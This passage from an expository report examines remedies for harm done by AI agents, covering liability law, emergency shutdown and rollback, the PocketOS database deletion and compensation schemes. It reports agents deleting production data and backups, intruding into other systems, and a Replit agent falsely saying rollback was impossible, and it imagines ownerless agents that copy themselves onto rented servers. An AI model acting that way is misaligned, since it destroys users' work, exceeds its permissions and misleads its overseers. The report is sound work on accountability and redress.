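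The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, including in cases that the product rules exclude. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Claims like Shambaugh's therefore still depend on national law.

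National law can help decide who owes the remedy. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves, and treated them as an expression of Google's own business activities. Under German law, a person can generally demand that the publisher of a false and damaging statement remove it and not repeat it, even if the publisher was not at fault. This rule suits AI summaries because only Google can change them. But a duty not to repeat falsehoods could be burdensome. Tests earlier in the year found mistakes in about 10 per cent of the summaries, and Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds.

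In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not reach the creators. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. As late as 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still described gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

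Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking under different tests. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, but a day later *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to do so. According to the fullest summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking statute. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases.

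Criminal punishment counts as satisfaction, so the bill offers more than money. It may also help stop the harm, because the hacking statute already allows some victims to seek injunctions. In March 2026 a federal court issued one against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reported in June that the case was on appeal. The bill's main limit is that it covers only hacking, so it would not address a defamatory post or a misdirected payment.

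Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters for bystanders such as Shambaugh. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and argued that existing tort law is flexible enough to address much of the problem (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

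The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without a new statute. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects talk of "rogue" agents as an attempt by companies to avoid blame. He said in September that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" This analogy is weaker when the agent did something nobody asked for, though the deployer still chose the permissions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails will in practice require firms to record who authorised each task and within what limits.

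The FTC's strength is changing companies' conduct. A 2023 settlement, for example, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Commission can also enforce the safety commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, although President Trump called them only "morally binding". But people harmed by an agent cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they depend on the Commission to bring a case.

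### Agents that nobody can trace

A claim under any of these laws needs a defendant. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents plainly belonged to OpenAI (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Shambaugh could not name a defendant because the deployer stayed anonymous.

One way to reduce anonymity is to register agents. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agent Name Service as a project on 10 November 2026. It is modelled on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses and, together with security certificates, lets people check who is behind a site. An agent with a registered name could be traced to the person who launched it. But a deployer who wants to hide will not register, so registration would help only if websites refused to deal with unregistered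 agents or limited what they could do. GitHub might let an unregistered agent read code but not post comments. Such a rule would also shut out harmless hobbyists and people with good reasons for anonymity, so it makes more sense for payments than for speech.

Tracing also gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes a draft of the AI AGENT Act that would help by requiring agents acting for consumers to keep real-time records of their actions and barring them from passing on their authority without the user's express consent.

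Courts can also make third parties identify a wrongdoer. In Norwich Pharmacal (1974), the House of Lords held that someone who innocently gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing must help the victim by disclosing who did it. An English court could apply this to a developer that hosts the model, a cloud company or a payment service, each of which may have a customer's name and card details. Shambaugh might have needed several orders, because his attacker had spread the work across models from several developers.

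Some agents may have no owner. Lopez imagines one that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Nobody had documented such a system by November 2026, although Lopez thinks current technology would allow it. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone is accountable for them, using medieval English animal law as a model. Owners answered for their dogs, and people tolerated foxes but hunted wolves, the category that corresponds to dangerous agents without an owner.

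The table of remedies is very different for a wolf, because nobody can apologise or narrow its permissions. The companies that host its server or supply its model are responsible for stopping it, and so is the state, whose duty of due diligence under Velásquez Rodríguez does not depend on identifying the culprit. The state must also ensure that somebody pays compensation.

An industry-funded scheme could compensate people harmed by AI agents when no liable party can be found or can pay. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, where no liable party exists or the liable party is insolvent. A similar levy on AI companies would make careful firms subsidise careless ones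 unless it varied with risk. People could also easily invent claims that an unknown agent had harmed them. To limit false claims, the Bureau generally refuses to pay for property damage alone when nobody can identify the vehicle. An AI fund could instead require server logs or other independent evidence that an agent caused the loss.

### Legal personality for agents

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected the same year that people would use such persons to avoid liability. A company could make a risky agent a separate legal person, give it no money, and avoid paying compensation when it hurt someone.

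Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the bot had promised a customer a discount. The tribunal sided with the customer. Schneier argues that letting businesses avoid liability by blaming faulty AI would reward them for replacing people with it. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, people and companies sued over AI that they built, altered or used cannot defend themselves by claiming that it acted autonomously. The Future of Life Institute would go further and have statutes declare that an AI model is not a legal person.

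Supporters of legal personality for agents can reply that the law could keep the company fully liable and make the agent liable as well, or require each agent to carry insurance, as drivers do. That removes most of the danger, but also most of the benefit, because an insurance requirement works just as well if the deployer holds the policy.

The better argument for making agents legal persons concerns ownerless agents, where there is no company to shield. If an agent controls a wallet, its victims need a way to reach the money, and a court could order a legal person to pay. But courts can already proceed against property without treating it as a person. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim even if the owner never appears. A court could take an ownerless agent's wallet in much the same way, provided someone can get the keys.

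## Stopping the harm and restoring what was lost

Whoever can stop an agent that is causing harm should do so before anyone has settled who pays, because each minute of delay can add to the harm and liability can be decided just as well later.

### The first hours

An emergency response has four steps, normally in this order:

1. Suspend the agent, along with any copies, scheduled jobs and other agents it has started.
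2. Revoke its credentials, meaning every password, key and token it could use.
3. Quarantine the model if the fault may lie there. The developer stops everyone except investigators from running that version, and keeps the weights.
4. Warn the people whom the harm may have reached.

Suspending an agent means pausing it and keeping its notes and logs, which investigators still need. The pause should also be narrow. In 2026 Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, blamed Google Cloud for a major outage after Google suspended its whole account by mistake (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

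Revocation has to cover every credential the agent could read, including those nobody meant it to have, such as the token the PocketOS agent used. If nobody can reach the machine an agent runs on, revocation should come first, because the service that issued a key can cancel it without access to that machine.

Only the developer can quarantine a hosted model, which cuts off every other customer. OpenAI quarantined a model after the Hugging Face intrusion, but one misdirected deposit would hardly justify that step.

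The warning comes last only because the other steps should take minutes. It should tell people what the agent had access to and what they can do about it. After the letting agency's agent sent a tenant's €1,800 to a stranger, the most urgent call was to the bank, which might still have been able to freeze the money.

To check that the agent has stopped, someone should try its old credentials and confirm that each service refuses them. They should then watch for new activity in records the agent cannot alter, such as the bank's.

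### Orders that compel a stop

A victim can ask a court for an injunction against a deployer who refuses to act, and the court can grant a temporary one before it decides the case. In US federal courts, applicants must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. Irreparable harm is easier to prove while the agent is still running. But Shambaugh would have struggled to get a temporary injunction, because American courts very rarely restrain speech before trial.

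English courts can grant injunctions against "persons unknown", which helps when the deployer is anonymous. A hosting company that knows of the order and helps to defeat it risks punishment for contempt of court.

A recall protects everyone who has the product, including people who never went to court. Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. That duty has little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

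The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can act faster when life or safety is threatened. Article 63(2) of the American Convention on Human Rights lets it order provisional measures, which bind a state before judgment, in cases of "extreme gravity and urgency" and when necessary to avoid irreparable damage to persons. It first did so in January 1988, during Velásquez Rodríguez and two related cases, when it ordered Honduras to protect the remaining witnesses after gunmen killed one man who had testified and another whom the Court had summoned. The threat need not come from the state itself. In 2000 the Court ordered Colombia to protect the residents of San José de Apartadó from paramilitaries.

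A deleted company database would not meet that test, but a state's AI agent cutting off disabled people's home care might. The order would go to the state, which would have to switch off its own agent or use its powers over a private one. If the case is not yet before the Court, only the Inter-American Commission can make the request, which adds a step when time is short. The International Court of Justice ruled in LaGrand that its own provisional measures are also binding.

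Regulators could borrow the Inter-American test to decide whether to halt an agent before hearing the company's side. They can judge its criteria of gravity, urgency and irreparability from early evidence.

### Running the actions backwards

Restitution should start after the agent has stopped, or the agent may redo what people are undoing. The most precise method is rollback. Before each action, the software that runs the agent records the action and its inverse, the action that would cancel it. To roll back, someone runs the inverses in reverse order. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for long database jobs in 1987.

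Suppose the letting agency's agent wrongly raises a tenant's rent.

| Step | Action | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the rent from €900 to €950 | Set the rent to €900 |
| 2 | Change the rent from €950 to €1,000 | Set the rent to €950 |
| 3 | Move the tenant's file to the archive | Move the file back |
| 4 | Email the tenant about the new rent | None, but the agency can send a correction |

The agency works from the bottom up. It sends the correction, restores the file, and sets the rent to €950 and then to €900. Working from the top down would leave the rent at €950. If actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ turned the original state s₀ into sₙ, then applying aₙ⁻¹ first and a₁⁻¹ last gives s₀ again. This holds only if every inverse exists and nobody else has changed anything in the meantime.

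A deletion can't be undone unless someone kept a copy, so a system designed for rollback hides a file first and erases it later. Changes by other people are harder to deal with. If a clerk has since corrected the rent to €920, resetting it to €900 would overwrite the clerk's work. The rollback should check that each value is still the one the agent left, and refer any mismatch to a person. Each step should also be safe to repeat, in case the rollback crashes halfway and has to be rerun. Resetting the rent to €900 again does no harm, but a €50 refund could be paid twice. The log has to be stored where the agent has no write access.

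Even a perfect log covers only the systems that the deployer controls. Taking down a leaked photograph does not retrieve the copies that strangers have made. Passwords and keys are a partial exception, because an owner who acts quickly can make a copy useless by replacing the original. In October 2026 an attacker obtained secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces at Railway, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

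Messages fail in a similar way. The letting agency can send a correction, but the tenant may already have given notice on the flat.

Trades can usually be reversed, but at a cost. If an agent wrongly sells 1,000 shares at €40 and the price has risen to €44 by the time anyone notices, buying them back costs an extra €4,000. Exchanges cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but not many. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

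| Class of action | Examples | Before the agent acts | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a record, hiding a file | Log the inverse | Run the inverse and ask the owner to check the result |
| Reversible at a cost | Selling shares, erasing work that people can redo | Cap the possible cost | The party at fault pays for the restoration |
| Irreversible | Publishing a private photograph, giving a fatal dose | Require a human's approval | Limit the spread and turn to the other forms of reparation |

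The middle class of harm needs the most judgement. An unsupervised agent reportedly erased a television season's finished edit weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Editors can redo the work, but they cannot recover the broadcast date. If redoing the work would be disproportionate, the deployer should pay compensation instead.

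A reversible action can also become irreversible with time. A bank may be able to stop a payment for only a few minutes, and a hidden file can be restored only until the system erases it. The deployer should therefore sort actions by how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, and treat doubtful actions as irreversible.

### PocketOS

For a weekend, PocketOS did not know which class its loss belonged to. The agent deleted the company's database on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the next day and a half in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote before the outcome was known. He wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway, the company's cloud provider, stored on the same volume.

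Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this should not have been possible, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

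On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when the two men made contact. It took about two days from the deletion. University of Cambridge guidance on restoring IT services measures recovery time from when someone triggers recovery. That is a fair way to judge the technicians, but it leaves out the time the victim had already spent without the data.

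Railway still had the data. Its employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) was slightly more cautious and said "apparently in full". PocketOS could check whether the recovery was complete by comparing the restored bookings with the payment records Crane had used on the Saturday.

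So accounts written that weekend overstate the permanent loss. In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production data. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit then improved its rollback system and separated test databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025). Victims should press the hosting company on whether data can be recovered before they accept that it is gone.

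Railway restored the data, but the rental firms still lost a working Saturday, which is a matter for compensation. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly on its role when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

On 1 May, Railway (2026) also announced that volume deletions through its programming interface, the route the agent had used, would now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did on its dashboard. This would have saved PocketOS, whose founder noticed at once. But a deletion made on a Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, so a firm that closes for the weekend could still notice too late.

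The new delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. Another customer lost bookings and financial records through a command run inside the database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The accepted answer in docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that Railway cannot reverse individual commands unless the customer has made backups. Backups can also fail. In the case mycal2 described in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, every backup was made after the loss and held an empty database, so Railway had to rebuild the records from the deleted data.

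### What happened after 1,060 incidents

PocketOS got its data back within days, which may be unusual. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined responses to 1,060 incidents that volunteers had recorded in AIAAIC, a public repository, before December 2024. The researchers built their categories by hand from 200 incidents in which someone had done more than issue a statement, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to apply the categories to the whole set. One incident can appear in several rows.

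| Goal | Action | Incidents | Involving AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 0 |
| Acknowledgment | Statement by those responsible | 541 | 489 |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 72 |
| Attribution | Legal action | 176 | about 10 |
| Remedy | Penalties | 114 | about 12 |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 53 |
| Reform | Design changes | 112 | 109 |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 97 |
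| Reform | Discontinuation | 47 | 39 |
| Reform | Change of law or policy | 79 | 29 |

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and led removals or recalls in 97, but provided compensation in only 53. None of the ten categories covers restoring what the victim lost, unless one counts refunds, which fall under compensation.

Removal usually belongs under cessation. Xiao and colleagues warn that it can leave design flaws in place, so that similar harm recurs in a new setting. Yet their summary table lists it as reform, which overstates how much reform took place. They found some reform in 28 per cent of incidents, but the three kinds other than removals and recalls add up to at most 238 incidents, or 22 per cent. Discontinuing a product goes further, but Xiao and colleagues note that companies do not have to explain the decision or stick to it, and similar features sometimes return in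 modified form.

The smaller counts are rough. The language model agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of actions, and errors matter more in rare categories. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 2 per cent of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 compensation cases would be errors. The repository also relies on press coverage, so it misses private settlements and unpublicised repairs. Most of the incidents involved ordinary AI systems rather than agents.

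### Deleting a model

Regulators have sometimes required a company to destroy the model behind a product as well as remove the product, as the FTC did in a series of settlements. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent. The doorbell camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo and Rite Aid agreed to similar terms in 2023.

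FTC administrative orders generally last twenty years, so those from this period may still be in force. But the companies settled, so the cases did not establish that the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. The present Commission is also willing to undo orders it disagrees with. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. Brinsa reports that Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented in that case, arguing that a tool with lawful uses is not illegal merely because someone could misuse it. That objection doesn't really apply to the deletion orders, which rested largely on how the companies had collected or used people's data.

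Deleting the model suits harm by agents less well. It makes sense if a company trained the model on private data that an agent gathered. If the model behaves badly, retraining may fix the fault, whereas deletion also takes the model away from every careful user. Whoever orders deletion should first have a sealed copy placed with an independent body as evidence.

No order can reliably delete a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who downloaded the file can run it on their own computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. People also modify the weights and share the new versions under other names. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta's later takedown requests could remove particular copies but not all of them.

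A carmaker can trace the owners of recalled cars, and a recall is easier still if it controls the software. Xiao and colleagues cite Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars, which used a software update to remove a driving mode. A developer of published weights can only end the licence, warn people, and ask the main hosting sites to remove the files, which is a strong reason to test such models harder before release. Weights that cannot be withdrawn can also help defenders. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* acknowledges that Hugging Face reportedly used a model running on its own machines against OpenAI's.

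### The attempt to freeze development

The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are seeking a far wider form of cessation. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

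The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts issue injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern AI that improves itself and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance and quote company leaders' own warnings. No court had ruled by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

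The claim about hacking is the strongest, because hacking is already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to actual incidents. The duty to cease covers a series of such incidents if more are likely. The claim against developing general intelligence is weaker, because no statute forbids such development and a chief executive's estimate that things may go badly is evidence of a risk, not of a wrong already under way.

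The companies could also argue that a single judge should not set national technology policy, and California courts can decline to issue injunctions under this law when a case depends on complex economic policy. The companies may also challenge the nonprofits' right to sue. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted as grounds to sue in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

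The freeze also faces a practical objection, because it would bind five American companies and leave every other developer free to continue. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). The plaintiffs' best answer is that a court can only deal with the defendants in front of it, and that a competitor's conduct does not excuse what the defendants do. Four of the five companies also face a suit with the opposite complaint, that they illegally agreed to slow AI development.

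Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked in September for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, though there is no agreed test for that yet. Narrower requests would be easier for a court to grant and to check. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. It could end that pause whenever it judged the safeguards sufficient, but violating an injunction would put it in contempt of court.

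## Compensating, rehabilitating and acknowledging the people harmed

Switching off an agent and restoring data does not make up for what people lost in the meantime, such as the rental firms' Saturday of work in the PocketOS case. People rarely receive payment for such losses. Xiao and colleagues found compensation in only 65 of the 1,060 incidents they examined.

Compensation is harder to organise when one fault harms many people, a particular danger with agents because every copy has the same faults. Suppose a firm sells landlords a tenant-screening agent that searches court records, decides which entries belong to an applicant, and emails the landlord a report. The agent matches people only by name and year of birth, and 10,000 applicants lose flats because of other people's evictions.

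### Which losses count

Principle 20 of the UN General Assembly's Basic Principles lists five types of loss that a victim can claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers much less.

| Head of damage in principle 20 | What an applicant might lose | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental harm | Depression after months in a hostel | Covered if a doctor certifies a recognised condition |
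| Lost opportunities | A job in a city where they could not rent | Not covered on its own |
| Material damage and lost earnings | Higher rent somewhere else | Covered only if it follows from injury, property damage or data loss |
| Moral damage | The humiliation of being taken for a bad debtor | Covered only if it follows from such damage and national law allows it |
| Legal, expert, medical and social costs | A lawyer's bill for clearing their name | Medical costs covered; legal costs depend on national rules |

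Most of the 10,000 applicants would get nothing under the Directive. English negligence law has similar gaps, since claimants can seldom recover purely financial loss, and can recover for distress only if it amounts to a psychiatric illness. European data protection law helps more because it lets people claim for distress caused by unlawful use of their personal data, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the distress doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. But each applicant would still have to prove their distress, and few would sue alone for perhaps a few hundred euros. Under principle 13, states should try to develop procedures that let groups of victims claim together.

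Group claims can fail to compensate people for their legal costs. In 2019 the British Post Office settled with 555 branch managers, known as subpostmasters, for £42.75 million. Most of the money went to the company that had funded their litigation, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). The government later had to set up a second scheme to compensate the same people.

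### Three schemes for harm done through software

None of the three largest recent redress schemes for harm from automated systems involved an AI agent. Australia's Robodebt used a fixed calculation, and the UK Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which parents to investigate, but officials made the decisions.

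The Dutch figures below come mainly from the finance ministry's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The Australian figures are from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), and the British figures are from the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

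| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | The tax office treated parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits | The government averaged people's annual income to claim that they had received too much benefit | The software showed false shortfalls, and the Post Office made subpostmasters repay them or prosecuted them |
| Victims | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025 | About 433,000 | Over 13,300 paid by July 2026 |
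| Compensation | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | A$112 million, then up to A$475 million more, besides refunds | About £1.67 billion by July 2026 |
| Time taken | From a promise of €30,000 each in December 2020 to a target of the end of 2027 | From the end of the scheme in November 2019 to a projected last payment in July 2028 | From May 2020, and still open |
| Main failure | Slow review of each case | A settlement before the facts were known | The wrongdoer ran the scheme and badly underestimated the claims |

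The Dutch operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Only about a quarter of that was compensation, and the rest went on things like clearing debts, payments to children, local support and administration. A quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents, a third of all recognised victims, whom the full review later accepted. The full reviews took years, and the agency missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts set for its decisions.

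In 2020 the Australian government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, which SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts at more than A$1.8 billion. Most of this must have been cancelled debt, since the government had collected only about A$751 million. The first settlement, for A$112 million, followed in 2021. A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, which supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The second settlement was for A$475 million, more than four times the first.

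Victims of an AI agent could easily settle too early. A company may offer a quick payment in the first week, before anyone outside the company has seen the logs, in exchange for a promise not to sue. Victims should be able to take that money as an interim payment and keep the right to claim more if the investigation finds something worse.

In Britain the Post Office ran the main compensation scheme itself. It expected a few hundred claims but received 2,417 by the first deadline. It could not afford to pay them, so it stopped processing claims until the government agreed to fund the awards. By July 2026 the scheme had received 14,609 claims. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the process slow and adversarial and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. By October, 87 per cent of claims were settled and total compensation had passed £1.7 billion,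 according to Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*. Lloyd also reports a new investigation into the software that the Post Office used before Horizon. An inquiry into a faulty AI agent should likewise ask whether earlier versions had the same fault.

Much of this applies to AI agents. In all three cases the organisation held the evidence and trusted its own system over the people who complained, and the first estimate of the scale of the harm was usually wrong. Two differences make redress harder with agents. The Dutch, Australian and British authorities had their victims' names and addresses, but an agent may harm strangers who can be identified only from its logs, if at all. Governments also ended up paying for all three schemes, whereas a private deployer can run out of money.

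### Flat payments and individual assessment

A compensation scheme can give everyone the same sum, assess each person's loss, or let people choose. The National Audit Office found that on the main Horizon scheme a fixed payment of £75,000 took an average of 95 working days from claim to payment, against 247 for a full assessment. On the scheme for the subpostmasters who had sued, the figures were 24 and 147, but these count only from when a claim has all its evidence. Counted from registration, the averages were 224 and 521 working days, which is closer to how long claimants waited.

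The sums differ even more. In that second scheme, full assessments averaged £724,262, nearly ten times the flat payment. People with small losses had most reason to take the flat payment, so those who took it didn't necessarily lose out by that much. Still, some will have been underpaid and others overpaid. The British business department accepts both risks, and a greater risk of fraud, in return for speed.

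Flat payments may also bring in people who would otherwise not claim. Claims on the main Horizon scheme roughly tripled between October 2024 and January 2026, and the National Audit Office links the rise to the fixed sum. But the Post Office had introduced that sum in March 2024, and claims began to rise sharply only around November, when it was sending 19,700 letters to potential claimants. The letters probably caused much of the increase.

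Robodebt claimants can also choose between a set payment and an assessment. The set payment is A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government had collected money it was not owed. Assessed payments are capped at A$20,000 for stress and similar harm and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, for especially high-handed conduct, have no cap. If the assessed claims total more than the money left, everyone's assessed payment falls in proportion. The court expects payments to be close to the full amounts.

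The tenant-screening case shows the effects of these choices, using illustrative figures. Suppose 6,000 applicants lost €1,000 each, 3,000 lost €5,000, and 1,000 lost €30,000 because they also lost a job or a home. The total loss is €51 million. The scheme has 50 caseworkers, who each work 1,500 hours a year and cost €80 an hour. A flat claim takes two hours and a full assessment takes 20. One person in five lacks the evidence for a full assessment and gets only half of what they lost.

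| Design | Payments | Running cost | Total | Last payment | People underpaid | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 for everyone | €50.0m | €1.6m | €51.6m | 3 months | 10% | €25.0m |
| Full assessment for everyone | €45.9m | €16.0m | €61.9m | 32 months | 20% | €5.1m |
| Choice of €5,000 or assessment | €72.0m | €3.0m | €75.0m | 6 months | 2% | €3.0m |
| Choice of €1,000 or assessment | €46.5m | €7.4m | €53.9m | 15 months | 8% | €4.5m |

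When people can choose between a flat €5,000 and an assessment, 9,000 take the flat sum (18,000 hours of work) and 1,000 ask for an assessment (20,000 hours). The caseworkers work a combined 6,250 hours a month, so they need about six months.

Paying everyone €5,000 underpays half as many people as assessing everyone, but the shortfall is five times as large and falls entirely on the people who lost most. Letting people choose between the flat sum and an assessment fixes that. But with a €5,000 flat sum, this is the most expensive design, because 6,000 people get €4,000 more than they lost. If the company can afford the extra €24 million, it is worth paying to finish in six months. If money is limited, the €24 million comes out of the payments to people who lost their homes, and offering the choice with a €1,000 flat sum is better.

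The figures in the table are calculated as if everybody claims. Only 34.4 per cent of the people covered by the second Robodebt settlement had registered when the court approved it. The judge called the rate neither high nor low, since many of those affected probably "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy". If the same share of applicants registered here, about two-thirds would get nothing under any of the four designs, so raising that share matters more than choosing between the designs. The first Robodebt settlement required no registration, and a screening firm that has the applicants' names should likewise send the flat sum without waiting for a claim and let people ask for more afterwards.

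The Dutch case shows that a flat sum may not settle every claim. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received the €30,000 minimum after the full review, but around 19,000 parents have applied for compensation for further damage, and only about 3,300 of those cases are finished. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the government is now moving to a single flat-rate scale for further damage, with individual calculation for complicated cases. Offering both the scale and individual calculation from the start would have been quicker.

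The cost of delivering redress also needs monitoring. Lawyers' fees for operating the Horizon schemes had reached £126.1 million by June 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The fees equalled 9 per cent of the redress paid on the main scheme and 26 per cent on the scheme for overturned convictions. In the Robodebt case, the litigation funder asked for A$71.25 million of the victims' money, and the court allowed A$35 million. The remaining compensation averages roughly A$3,500 for each of the about 125,000 registered claimants counted by The New Daily (2026).

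### Care and corrected records

The company should pay an independent provider to offer a first few sessions of psychological care to anyone on the list of victims, without asking them to give up any claim. A cheque isn't a good substitute, because people in distress may have to spend it on rent. Nor should people have to prove a psychiatric illness before they get care. One person who objected to the Robodebt settlement argued that people in severe hardship often could not afford to see a doctor, so they have no records to show how the debt affected them.

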